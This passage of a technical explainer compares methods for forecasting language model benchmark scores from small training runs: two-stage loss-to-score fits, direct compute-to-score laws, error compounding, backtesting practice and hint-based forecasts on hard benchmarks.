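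The same study tested two other surrogate variables. One was loss on C4, a public collection of web text. The other took the wrong answers into account by using the negative logarithm of the correct answer's share of the probability among the listed options, computed from losses normalized for answer length. The table gives the errors in the final score, in points, for the 7B and 13B targets.

| | Task loss | C4 loss | Loss counting wrong answers |
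|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 / 0.3 | 1.1 / 2.6 | 9.0 / 10.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 / 2.1 | 3.7 / 4.7 | 5.9 / 8.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 / 10.0 | 1.0 / 1.7 | 4.5 / 5.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 / 11.1 | 0.9 / 2.5 | 13.1 / 12.3 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.0 / 3.5 | 5.1 / 5.3 |

(The paper's own averages differ a little because they leave out OpenBookQA.)

Counting the wrong answers made the loss easier to convert into a score. Given the target model's true loss, the second-stage error averaged 2.75%, compared with 3.6% for task loss. But the loss values lie very close together. On PIQA, which has two options per question, random guessing corresponds to a loss of 0.69 and 83% accuracy to a loss of 0.65. An error of 0.6% in the 13B model's predicted loss became an error of 2.9% in its predicted score. In the first stage, the shortest and longest ladder runs of a given model size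 also consistently fell on opposite sides of the fitted curve. This suggests that the formula has the wrong shape for this loss. If so, the error would probably grow at larger scales.

C4 loss did well partly because all the models share one recipe, and partly because it avoids the faulty ARC curves. The researchers still prefer task loss because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have over 10,000 questions each and so give the most reliable comparison. They also argue that web text may have little to do with a benchmark in a new domain. Both reasons are sensible, but the paper describes C4 loss as having higher errors overall, which does not match its average error. A forecaster with a single ladder could compute both forecasts with almost no extra work and treat a large disagreement as a warning.

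### Noise between snapshots

To help identify in advance which forecasts will fail, Bhagia and colleagues measured how much task loss and accuracy varied across the last ten snapshots of the largest ladder run, between which the model hardly changes. If a measurement varies a lot between nearly identical models, the points used to fit the curves are unreliable, and so is the target score used to check the forecast.

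This analysis adds BoolQ and WinoGrande, two noisy benchmarks excluded from the main study. Across the ten tasks, the noise in task loss had a correlation of 0.82 with the 7B model's second-stage error, which is the error when the true loss is already known. This figure depends heavily on WinoGrande, which had the noisiest loss and by far the largest error. Without it, the correlation falls to about 0.33. Even with WinoGrande included, the noise in task loss has a correlation of only about 0.3 with the error of the complete forecast.

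Noise in the loss is still a rough guide to which tasks can be forecast well. The four tasks with the steadiest loss, HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQa and MMLU, were also the four that the ladder forecast best. But measuring noise cannot detect a curve fitted with the wrong E, because even a perfectly steady loss can level off later than the ladder predicts.

### Other curves from loss to score

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, forecast the average error rate over 17 tasks instead of the score on each one. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three web datasets, using between 5 and 640 tokens per parameter.

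Their first-stage formula is a version of the one above. They assumed that α and β are equal and replaced N and D with compute C and the number of tokens per parameter, M. Since C = 6ND and M = D/N, it follows that N = √(C/6M) and D = √(CM/6), and the formula becomes

L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η)) · C^(−η), with η = α/2.

In this form, training longer than optimal raises the removable loss by a constant factor but does not change the rate of improvement with compute. The researchers fitted the four constants to five small runs. The curve predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%, although that run took 300 times as much compute as those five.

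For the second stage, they used an exponential curve from C4 loss to the average error rate:

error rate = ε − k·e^(−γL).

Here ε is the error rate of a very weak model, and k and γ set how quickly the error rate falls as the loss improves. When the loss is well above the sigmoid's halfway point, the 1 in the sigmoid's denominator hardly matters and the sigmoid is close to an exponential, so the two curves nearly agree for weak models. At the halfway point, the matching exponential is twice as far above the floor as the sigmoid, and it keeps accelerating where the sigmoid levels off. The exponential has one fewer constant, which helps when there are few models to fit, but it has no ceiling and should fail as scores approach 100%.

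Gadre and colleagues joined the two curves to predict the average error rate of 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on the three datasets. The forecasts were off by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.94% of the true value. The 0.05% figure was probably partly luck, and it rose to 10.64% when the researchers removed the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the largest in the second-stage fit. Including that model had raised the compute used for the forecast from 2.4 × 10¹⁹ to 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. A few small runs were enough to predict loss, but predicting scores required at least one model much closer in scale to the target.

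According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta forecast the performance of Llama 3 by first training small models with compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOPs and finding the best model size at each budget. It then fitted a straight line relating the logarithm of compute to the loss on the correct answers of ARC-Challenge. The forecast was for a model with 405 billion parameters trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 3,800 times the largest budget in the fit.

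The small models could not show the upper part of the sigmoid, so Meta added its older Llama 2 models to the second-stage fit. These provided real data where Bhagia and colleagues had used an artificial anchor point. But Llama 2 had a different data mixture and tokenizer, so Meta had to assume that models with equal loss get similar benchmark scores even when their training differs.

The forecast was quite accurate and only slightly too low. It is hard to tell how much of that accuracy came from the method, because the paper shows the result for only one benchmark and the finished model was probably near the ceiling (its fine-tuned version scored 96.9%). A sigmoid is almost flat there, so even a poor estimate of the loss would have produced a good estimate of the score. The straight line for loss is also a doubtful choice for longer extrapolations, because it has no E term and would eventually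 predict a loss below zero.

### Why averages are easier to predict

The forecasts for single tasks were much worse than those for the average. On HellaSwag, Gadre and colleagues missed the error rate by 26% of its true value for one training dataset and by about 80% for the other two. Their forecasts for ARC-Easy were off by 5% to 29%.

Much of the difference comes from averaging. If a forecast misses each of 17 tasks by about 5 points, and the errors are independent, the average will be off by only about 1.2 points. Averaging can also help when the errors aren't random. In the OLMo ladder, the predicted loss was too high on ARC-Easy and too low on CommonsenseQA, so the two errors would partly cancel.

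Averaging across tasks also smooths the curve. One task may begin to improve at a loss of 3.5 and another at 3.0, each with its own steep section. Their average rises more gradually, so a simple curve with few constants can fit it. The choice of tasks also helped. On each of the 17 tasks, at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance, so all of them gave a signal at small scale.

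Averaging across tasks does not remove errors that all the tasks share. If the first-stage fit predicts too low a loss, the predicted scores for every task will be too high, and so will their average. The average may also be of little use. A safety team that wants to know whether a model will be able to write working exploits, for example, learns little from an accurate forecast of its mean score on 17 unrelated tests.

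### Tuning the small models

The first-stage fit assumes that each small model is about as good as a model of its size can be. This depends on its hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate and the number of examples per step. If they are poorly chosen, the measured loss reflects them as well as the scale.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested how the first-stage fit depends on the number of training configurations tried at each model size. They trained models with random combinations of seven settings, fitted the first-stage formula to the best results from models of 4 to 34 million parameters, and checked it on models of up to 268 million. With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to estimate one. A law appeared with 64 combinations but extrapolated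 poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

Small models need so many attempts because good settings are rare for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random attempts would find a good combination about 28% of the time for the smaller model and 73% of the time for the larger one. A light search adds noise and also makes the smallest models look worse than they should, which exaggerates the improvement from scale and can make the forecast too optimistic.

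Other choices mattered less. Researchers disagree about which parameters to count, but all six definitions that Lourie and colleagues compared gave reasonable laws. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut the squared error on the largest models by 98%, but a rough law was visible even without it.

Not every ladder needs 256 combinations per size. Bhagia and colleagues used one combination per size, which they derived from the 7B target's settings with a published rule, and their smallest model had 190 million parameters, where tuning is easier. Gadre and colleagues trained 435 models to find good settings before their main experiment. Smaller models need more searching, but each run takes far less compute. One run at a billion parameters takes about as much compute as 65,000 runs at 4 million.

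Even thorough tuning does not make long extrapolations safe. Lourie and colleagues drew independent samples of 128 runs at each of the four smallest sizes and fitted a curve to each sample. The curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of E varied widely, and E makes up most of the prediction far beyond the data. In one comparison of two model designs, the researchers predicted a different winner at large scale depending on whether they gave both designs the same E or fitted it separately for each.

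### A checklist for the two fits

Choices to make before fitting:

- Give the ladder the target's data mixture, tokenizer, architecture and learning-rate schedule, and use only finished runs for the first stage.
- Search for good settings at every size, most heavily at the smallest.
- Spend spare compute on one larger model before training the small ones for longer.
- Use N and D if the target's ratio of tokens to parameters differs from the ladder's. Fit the compute-only curve too, and compare.
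- Choose benchmarks with thousands of questions and little movement between late snapshots.
- Decide which tasks to leave out before looking at the forecasts.

Signs that a forecast may be wrong:

- The fitted E is zero, or is only just below the loss of the best ladder model.
- The sigmoid's floor is far from the score that guessing gives.
- The forecast falls on a part of the sigmoid where the only support is an anchor point or models trained on other data.
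- The curve misses the ladder runs in a pattern, for example by always predicting too high a loss for the longest runs.
- Two surrogates give very different scores.
- Leaving out the largest ladder model changes the forecast by more than the error the forecaster could accept.

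## Two fits or one: how errors add up

A two-stage forecast puts a predicted loss into the sigmoid, so an error in the loss causes an error in the predicted score. How large the score error is depends on where the target model lies on the curve.

### From an error in loss to an error in score

Over a short distance a sigmoid is close to a straight line, so for small errors

error in score ≈ slope of the sigmoid × error in loss.

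The size of the slope is

k × (score − floor) × (ceiling − score) / (ceiling − floor),

where k is the steepness from the second-stage fit. This is largest halfway between the floor and the ceiling and shrinks towards zero at both ends.

Suppose an invented benchmark has a floor of 0%, a ceiling of 100% and a steepness of 12 per bit (with loss in bits per byte). At 50% accuracy the slope is 12 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 3, so an error of 0.02 bits moves the forecast by about 6 points. At 2% accuracy the slope is 12 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.24, and the same error moves the forecast by about half a point. Relative to the score, though, the forecast error is larger at 2% accuracy, where it is about a quarter of the score, compared with about an eighth at 50%.

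How much an error in bits changes the predicted score depends on the slope of the curve at the target model. If every ladder model scores around 2%, an error of 0.02 bits barely changes their predicted scores, but it changes the prediction for a target at 50% almost 13 times as much. Van Adrichem and colleagues had this problem with the Delphi models. The largest model lies near the steepest part of the curve, so small errors in bits per byte became large errors in accuracy.

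The straight-line rule fails for larger errors. In the invented example, if the true accuracy is 2%, a predicted loss that is 0.1 bits too low gives a forecast of 6.3%, and one that is 0.1 bits too high gives 0.6%. A range around a forecast near the floor should therefore extend further up than down.

Real benchmarks differ a lot in steepness. The table uses the sigmoids that Bhagia and colleagues fitted to the OLMo ladder.

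| Benchmark | Steepness k | Effect of a 0.02-bit error at the steepest point |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 12.74 | 4.7 points |
| Social IQa | 7.16 | 2.1 points |
| MMLU | 4.83 | 1.8 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 2.21 | 1.0 points |

HellaSwag has by far the steepest curve of the eight tasks in that study. The ladder still forecast the task well because the loss on HellaSwag was among the easiest to predict.

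### Errors that cancel

The sigmoid also has its own error. The total error is the sum of the two, and since each can be positive or negative, they can add up or cancel. If they are unrelated, typical errors of 3 and 4 points combine to a typical error of about 5 points, the square root of 3² + 4².

Bhagia and colleagues forecast the 7B model's scores on ten tasks twice, once from its true loss and once from its predicted loss. Using the predicted loss gave a smaller error on four of the ten tasks. On Social IQa, the error fell from 4.7% of the score to 2.0%, and on WinoGrande, a noisy benchmark, it fell from 23.7% to 8.9%. On ARC-Challenge, however, it rose from 7.6% to 16.9%.

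In those four cases, both curves were wrong, but their errors happened to be in opposite directions and offset each other. There is no reason to expect this with the next model, so a forecaster who tests a two-stage method should report both the second-stage error and the final error.

Predicting a score through an intermediate variable introduces two sources of error, but it can still be more accurate than fitting the score directly to compute, because the direct fit's single error could be larger than the other two combined.

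### A direct fit that did better

The main evidence for direct fits comes from *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, by Jakub Krajewski, Amitis Shidani and colleagues at Apple. They carried out 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens of web text, code and maths. Their direct law is

−log Q = A / C^α,

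where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. The law applies to models with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, which was 20 in the main experiments. For multiple-choice benchmarks, Krajewski and colleagues first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. They estimated the guessing score from ten tiny models.

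This formula can produce an S-shaped curve with only two constants. If α is 0.3, each tenfold increase in compute roughly halves −log Q. For example, if −log Q starts at 4, it falls to 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and Q rises from 2% to 14%, 37%, 61% and 78%. The formula has no separate ceiling, so it implies that enough compute would give a perfect score. That cannot be right for a benchmark with mislabelled answers, and the researchers offer a variant with a lower ceiling.

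For the main test, they fitted the law to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. They left out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing, because those scores were noisy. They compared the law with a more flexible direct curve, which has six constants and allows a bend, and with two versions of the two-stage method. Both versions first predicted the loss on the correct answer, then converted it into accuracy, one with a straight line and the other with a sigmoid.

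| Method | Average error on larger models | Typical error on the runs in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, two constants | 1.5 points | 1.1 points |
| Direct, with a bend | 2.0 points | 0.7 points |
| Two-stage, straight line | 4.4 points | 2.3 points |
| Two-stage, sigmoid | 4.7 points | 1.7 points |

(The first column of errors is a mean absolute error, 0.015 and 0.047 for the first and last methods on a scale from 0 to 1. The second is a root-mean-square error.)

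The direct law's held-out error was about a third of the two-stage sigmoid's. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to compounding errors, in which the second stage amplifies the errors of the first. They say two-stage fits often match the training data better than direct fits but predict poorly beyond it.

Their averages do not support the part about the training data. Both two-stage methods fitted the training runs worse than both direct methods did, including when measured by R², the share of variation that a fit explains. The remark may be true of particular benchmarks, such as ARC-Challenge, where the researchers show a two-stage sigmoid that fits better than the curve with a bend. But on average, some of the two-stage error on larger models probably comes from curves that fitted the training runs poorly.

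Other results in the paper provide some evidence that the errors compound. A sigmoid fitted to the models' actual log-likelihoods on the correct answers had a typical error of about 0.9 points on the benchmarks used for the table. The full two-stage fit had a typical error of 1.7 points on its training runs, so the first stage seems to add error.

The average errors reported for the direct methods match the averages of only five of the twelve benchmarks, all multiple-choice (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag), although Krajewski and colleagues describe the averages as covering all twelve. Over all twelve, the direct law's error averaged 2.0 points and was largest on GSM8K, at 5.6 points. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a direct fit beats a two-stage one on maths or code, where answers are free-form.

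The paper was later accepted at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The abstract of that version keeps the two-constant law and the test on models with 6.7 times as much compute, but omits the claim that direct fits extrapolate better than two-stage ones. Apple's page for the paper still includes the claim. Researchers shorten abstracts for many reasons, so the omission is only a weak sign that the team has become less confident in it.

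### A direct fit that failed

The OLMo ladder study reached the opposite conclusion. Bhagia and colleagues merged their two formulas into one, which predicts accuracy directly from model size N and training tokens D:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−(A/N^α + B/D^β + E))).

This curve has nearly the same shape as the two-stage forecast, but no part of it has to match a measured loss. According to the main text, its average error on the two target models was more than 30 points, compared with about 4 points for the two-stage method.

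The failure looks less general in the appendix, where the one-step fit was worse on only four of the eight tasks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and Social IQa. On CommonsenseQA, the fitted curve did not depend on model size, so the fitting procedure had clearly broken down.

The two descriptions are hard to reconcile. If the one-step fit did at least as well as the two-stage method on the other four tasks, its errors there added up to at most about 15 points for the 7B model. An average error above 30 points over all eight tasks would then require an average of at least 56 points on the four tasks where it did badly. Given the scores the model achieved, a forecast between 0% and 100% could be off by at most about 62 points, so the fits would have had to be almost as wrong as possible on all four. Either way, the 30-point figure reflects a few failed fits and is a poor guide to how direct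 forecasts usually perform.

### Why the results differ

The two studies tested different direct fits under different conditions.

| | Apple | OLMo ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Constants in the direct fit | 2 | 7 |
| Inputs | Compute | Model size and tokens |
| Runs available | Dozens | 16 |
| Target's compute, relative to the largest run in the fit | Up to 6.7 times in the main test | About 80 and 200 times |
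| Tokens per parameter | 20 throughout | 20 to 200 in the ladder, about 570 and 380 in the targets |
| Runs near the floor | Removed | Kept |

The number of constants probably matters most. The one-step fit has seven, which is a lot for 16 data points. The two-stage version has nine, but the data constrain them better. The measured losses determine five, and about 1,400 snapshots determine the other four. The one-step fit could not use those snapshots, because its formula for N and D applies only to finished runs.

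Extrapolating further makes any error in the fit worse. Suppose a direct law passes exactly through the largest run in the fit, but its exponent α is too low by 0.02. For a target whose true accuracy is 61%, the forecast will be about 1 point too low at 6.7 times that run's compute and about 3 points too low at 200 times. Apple's main test could easily have missed such an error. The researchers also ran a test in which they varied the cut-off between small and large runs. It extrapolated up to about 600 times and was more likely to reveal the error.

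A law that uses only compute also cannot account for the OLMo targets' higher ratio of tokens to parameters, but other direct fits can. Krajewski and colleagues extended theirs to

−log Q = A / N^α + B / D^β,

and tested it on the largest runs together with those trained on 160 tokens per parameter. The average error was 1.8 points. So direct fits are not limited to one ratio of tokens to parameters, but this test did not go beyond the scale of the other Apple experiments.

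Removing runs near the floor probably helped the direct law too, since a small change in a very low accuracy causes a large change in its logarithm. The paper mentions this filter only for the two-constant law. If the two-stage fits kept those runs, the comparison was not quite fair. The filter is sensible, but it needs enough models that score well above guessing, and on a hard benchmark there may be none.

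The Apple results most clearly support a direct fit when the forecaster has many finished runs above the floor, trains them all in the same proportions, and wants to predict a multiple-choice score less than one order of magnitude ahead. The OLMo results support using loss when there are few finished runs but many snapshots, and are good evidence against fitting a seven-constant curve to 16 points. Bhagia and colleagues did not try a simple direct law, so an obvious next experiment is to fit the four-constant Apple law to their ladder.

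Results in this field often conflict. Some studies find clear linear trends after simple transformations, but Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) write in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that it is unclear whether forecasts of this kind should be possible at all.

### The GPT-4 forecast

Direct forecasts predate this dispute. OpenAI's 2023 forecast of GPT-4's HumanEval results used a power law very similar to the one from Krajewski and colleagues at Apple. But OpenAI predicted the average log pass rate across individual problems, while Krajewski and colleagues predict the log of the average score.

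The result depends on whether pass rates are averaged before or after taking logarithms. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, its average pass rate is 45%. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives only 3%, because the hard problem lowers this average much more. If the model improves from 0.1% to 1% on the hard problem, the average pass rate rises by less than half a percentage point, while the log-based average rises from 3% to about 9%.

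The average logarithm of the pass rate is good at detecting early progress on hard problems. OpenAI used only problems that every model had solved at least once, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Converting a forecast of this average into the score that developers usually publish would require knowing how pass rates vary across problems. That conversion is much like the second stage that the direct method was supposed to avoid.

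OpenAI extrapolated across at least a factor of 1,000 in compute. The longest extrapolation in each of the two later studies was to about 600 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. OpenAI's result is impressive, but it was for one model on a filtered part of one benchmark. OpenAI also observed that performance on individual problems can get worse with scale even when the overall trend is smooth.

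Krajewski and colleagues also forecast HumanEval, using the ordinary score. Their two-constant law predicted the chance of success on one attempt with an average error of 1.7 points. A version that also covers repeated attempts was fitted to results for up to 32 attempts. Its average error was 2.8 points on larger models and higher numbers of attempts.

### Testing a forecast fairly

The natural test is to fit the curves to the smaller runs, predict the scores of the larger ones, and compare the predictions with the real scores. Holding out runs at random makes the test much too easy, because most of the held-out runs will lie between runs used in the fit.

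Only the error on held-out runs should decide between methods. Of the two direct curves in the Apple study, the one with a bend fitted the training runs better, with a typical error of 0.7 points compared with 1.1, but the simpler law predicted the larger, held-out models better on average. That ranking varies by benchmark, and the curve with a bend had the smaller prediction error on six of the twelve.

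Testing methods at only one cut-off between small and large runs is not enough, because a method can do well there by luck. Krajewski and colleagues moved the cut-off upwards from 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and counted a forecast as successful if its error was below 10% of the score. The two-constant law was the most reliable, while the two-stage fits had to include much larger models to succeed consistently. This is better evidence for the direct law than the single comparison at 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

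Forecasters should also state how far they extrapolate, measured from the largest run in the fit. The total compute of a ladder can make this distance look shorter than it is. The whole OLMo ladder used 3.2% of the 7B target's compute, which suggests a factor of about 30, but the target used about 80 times the compute of the largest single run. A backtest is most informative when it covers the same distance as the real forecast. To test a forecast at 100 times the compute of their largest run, forecasters should hold out the top factor of 100 in their own runs, even though this leaves only small models for the fit. If those models are too weak to fit anything, the real forecast has little support.

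Random variation between training runs also affects the result. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested their forecasting method at nine cut-offs. The average error was 10.2 points with one training run at each compute budget, and it fell to 3.3 points when they averaged over repeated runs with different random seeds. Without the repeats, they could easily have concluded that the method did not work.

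It helps to report errors both in points and as a percentage of the score. On LBPP, a coding benchmark, the direct law's error was only 1.5 points, but that was 13% of the score. A useful baseline predicts that the target model will score the same as the largest model in the fit. If a method barely beats this baseline, a small error mostly means the score did not change much.

Finally, a forecast needs a range as well as a single number. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that they report average errors without calibrated ranges. Bhagia and colleagues drew ranges around their sigmoids, but these start from a known loss and so leave out the first-stage error. A forecaster can include both errors by bootstrapping:

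1. Draw a new set of training runs at random from the originals, allowing repeats.
2. Refit both curves to that set and calculate the target's score.
3. Repeat this about a thousand times and report the range that contains, say, the middle 80% of the results.

The forecaster should draw whole runs, with all their snapshots, because snapshots from the same run are similar and drawing them separately would make the range much too narrow. Bootstrapping also assumes that the formulas are right, and an error in the shape of a curve can push all thousand forecasts in the same direction. The forecaster can check for this by making ranges at several cut-offs and counting how many contain the real score. If ranges meant to cover 80% of outcomes cover only half, the range for the real target should be wider.

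## Forecasting a benchmark that every small model fails

On a hard benchmark, every model in the ladder may score near the floor. The first-stage fit still works, because loss falls smoothly even in weak models. But the second-stage fit uses only near-zero scores, and many different sigmoids fit those.

Suppose a benchmark has a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%, and the best ladder model scores 1% at a loss of 0.9 bits per byte. Sigmoids with a steepness of 10 and 30 can both pass through that point. For a target model with a loss of 0.7, the shallow curve predicts a score of 7% and the steep one predicts 80%. The weaker ladder models hardly help to choose between the curves. At a loss of 1.0, the curves predict 0.4% and 0.05%, a difference of about one correct answer on a test of 250 questions.

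Some benchmarks may be even harder to forecast. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tasks on which scores stay at the guessing level until pretraining loss falls below a threshold. Scores from models whose loss is still above the threshold would then give no sign of the later rise.

Forecasters can borrow stronger models from elsewhere, fit only those snapshots that already score above the floor, or make the benchmark easier.

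### Borrowing stronger models

Meta used its older Llama 2 models to complete the sigmoid for Llama 3. Xiao, Cai and colleagues did something similar in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), but their aim was to compare models of different sizes by working out how large a standard model would have to be to match each one's score. This required a curve from size to score, but they trained only small models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, and most of these did no better than guessing.

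The researchers therefore fitted the two curves to different models. They used the small models to fit the curve from size and data to loss. To fit the curve from loss to score, they used well-trained MiniCPM-3 models and their snapshots, which had 0.5 billion to tens of billions of parameters. These had the same vocabulary as the small models but different training data. The surrogate variable was the loss on a worked solution, which included the final answer and reasoning steps that GPT-4o wrote.

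As a check, Xiao and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and predicted the scores of two models with tens of billions. They describe the predictions as effective but give no error figures. They used the larger models' measured losses as inputs, so the check tested only the second stage.

A model's equivalent size is found by running both curves backwards, from score to loss and then from loss to size. This is risky near the floor and the ceiling, where the sigmoid is almost flat and a small error in the score becomes a large error in the estimated size.

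### The Delphi forecasts

Delphi, the series of models whose GSM8K scores stay at the floor until about 10²² FLOPs, provides a much fuller test. Marin, an open project that develops language models, built the series for forecasting. Will Held and the Marin community described the results in *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit* (2026).

Marin's recipe turns a compute budget into a complete set of training settings. All the models share an architecture, a tokenizer and a mixture of web text, code and maths. The optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant. This removes the need for weight decay, which normally shrinks the weights during training, and leaves one less setting to tune. A fixed rule halves the learning rate for every tenfold increase in training tokens. Such rules reduce the risk that poorly tuned small models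 will distort the first-stage fit.

At each of the smaller compute budgets, Marin trained models of several sizes to see which had the lowest loss. Some were far from the best split of compute between size and data. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, for example, describes a model trained on about one token per parameter, whereas the largest Delphi run used 25.

Marin left the runs at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOPs out of the fit and preregistered a forecast of the largest run's final loss. That run trained a 25-billion-parameter model on 628 billion tokens. According to Marin, the forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of the final loss.

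This is excellent evidence for the first stage, stronger than a backtest would be. But the 0.2% error is a share of the whole loss, including the part that no amount of compute removes, so it is a larger share of the part that scaling can change. The forecast was also for pretraining loss, which is only loosely related to performance on any one benchmark.

Marin made two-stage forecasts for MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. The surrogate variable was the log-probability of the answer options for multiple-choice tasks and bits per byte for free-form tasks. Below about 10²¹ FLOPs, these measures improve while scores stay near chance, so Marin fitted the sigmoid to a pool of outside models. The models it evaluated alongside Delphi include Qwen 3, Llama 2 and 3, OLMo 2 and an earlier Marin model with 8 billion parameters.

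In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem and colleagues tested this procedure on GSM8K with ten Delphi models, each trained with a different compute budget. They measured bits per byte on the benchmark's worked solutions. When they fitted both curves to only the smaller models, the forecast was almost zero no matter how many models they included. The largest model scored 25.9%, so the error stayed between 16 and 24 percentage points.

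They then added eleven outside models to the second-stage fit. This corrected the sigmoid, but forecasts from the smaller runs were still poor. The errors now came mainly from the curve that predicts bits per byte from compute, and the steep sigmoid magnified them.

Van Adrichem and colleagues measured bits per byte on the same ten models as Held. Because they used different problems and slightly different prompts, their values differed from Held's by 0.84% on average and 2.09% at most, which is several times the error in Marin's loss forecast. A forecaster should therefore measure the ladder and the outside models with exactly the same prompts and problems.

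A more basic limit of borrowing is that it requires outside models that already do well on the benchmark. It can help a developer who is catching up, but a developer training the strongest model in the world has no such models to use. Safety teams most need a forecast in that second case.

### Fitting only the snapshots above the floor

If the largest ladder models have just begun to score, a forecaster can fit the second stage to them and ignore the rest. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, trained 12 models with 43 million to 3 billion parameters and used them to predict models with 7 and 13 billion. Most of their six benchmarks needed more than 5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs before scores rose above guessing, which left only three finished models to fit. Snapshots provided many more points:

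1. They fitted a power law from compute to pretraining loss, using all 12 finished models.
2. They saved a snapshot after every thirtieth of each run and kept those with a lower training loss than before.
3. They discarded every snapshot that scored less than 5 points above guessing.
4. They fitted a straight line from loss to score through the remaining snapshots. A sigmoid had predicted less well in early trials.

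The forecasts were within 5% of the true score for the 7B model and within 10% for the 13B model on all six benchmarks. These were fairly short extrapolations, to about 5 and 10 times the compute of the largest ladder run. The 13B model was also trained on about half as many tokens per parameter as the ladder models, a difference that a curve based on compute alone leaves out. On HumanEval, the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts passed, so scores began to rise from near zero at a smaller scale than they would have with a single attempt.

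Chen and colleagues report that a direct fit did much worse, but they tried only a plain power law from compute to score. A power law has no ceiling and cannot stay at 25% before rising, the way multiple-choice scores do. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple tested a direct law that corrects for guessing and levels off at 100%, which would have been a fairer comparison.

The third step also introduces a slight bias. Near the cut-off, it keeps snapshots that scored well by chance and discards equally good ones that scored poorly, so the line is slightly too high at its lower end and therefore too shallow. Choosing snapshots by their loss instead would avoid this.

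Chen and colleagues extended the method to mixtures of general text and code. Average loss is a poor surrogate here, because adding code lowers the loss on code and raises it on other text. The average may not move even though the model's abilities have changed. They therefore predicted a separate loss for each of five domains, such as maths and Wikipedia, from the compute spent on general text and on code:

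domain loss = (total compute / a)^α × (general compute / b)^β × (code compute / c)^γ,

with six constants to fit for each domain. A very small neural network then converted the five losses into a score. The formula breaks down when there is no code at all, since the last factor becomes zero or infinite, although one of the mixtures had none.

The ladder had six model sizes up to 1 billion parameters, each trained with six different shares of code in the data, from 0% to 50%, plus one 3B model trained with 30% code. The researchers forecast the scores of 3B models with the other shares and a 7B model with 30%. Most errors were below 10%, but only the 7B model was larger than every model in the fit. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the errors were 20% to 30%. TriviaQA scores rose from below 12% to over 28% between 1 and 3 billion parameters, and the ladder had almost no models in that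 range.

The method was useful for choosing data. It predicted that 1B models would do best on RACE, a reading test, with 1% code, and on ARC-Challenge with 22% code. The researchers trained both models, and each scored higher on its benchmark than the models trained on any of the six original mixtures. But when every model used the same mixture, forecasts from five losses were worse than forecasts from one. The five losses then rise and fall together, so the extra four add no information, and errors in predicting them can make the forecast worse.

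Fitting snapshots above the floor is impossible if no ladder model has scored above it. The forecaster then has to get a signal from models that fail the benchmark.

### Giving the models hints

Van Adrichem and colleagues do this by helping the small models. A hint level, H, controls the amount of help, and H = 0 is the original benchmark. They tried three kinds of hint:

- **Truncation** puts the beginning of a worked solution in the prompt. At H = 0.3, the model sees the first 30% of it.
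- **Masking** shows the whole solution with some words hidden at random. At H = 0.3, the model sees 30% of the words.
- **Logit mixing** combines the model's predictions with those of a stronger model, called the teacher, which has the solution in its own prompt.

For truncation and masking, the researchers removed the final answer from the solution so that the model could not simply copy it.

Logits are the raw scores that a model gives each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. Logit mixing adds H times the teacher's logits to the model's own. This is the same as multiplying the model's probability for each token by the teacher's probability raised to the power H, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the model gives the right one a probability of 10% while the teacher gives it 90%. The mixed probability of the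 right token is 10% at H = 0, 25% at H = 0.5, 50% at H = 1 and 90% at H = 2.

With hints, even weak models begin to score. Without them, Delphi models trained with less than 10²² FLOPs solved between 0.5% and 2% of GSM8K problems. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upwards solved more than 7%. Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, and more help had much the same effect as more compute. The researchers therefore fitted one formula to all the models and hint levels together:

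score = max(floor, low + (high − low) / (1 + e^(−(aC + bH + c)))).

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute. The six constants to fit are a, b, c, the floor, and the low and high ends of the sigmoid. Compute and hints affect the score only through the sum aC + bH, so a tenfold increase in compute has the same effect as raising H by a/b.

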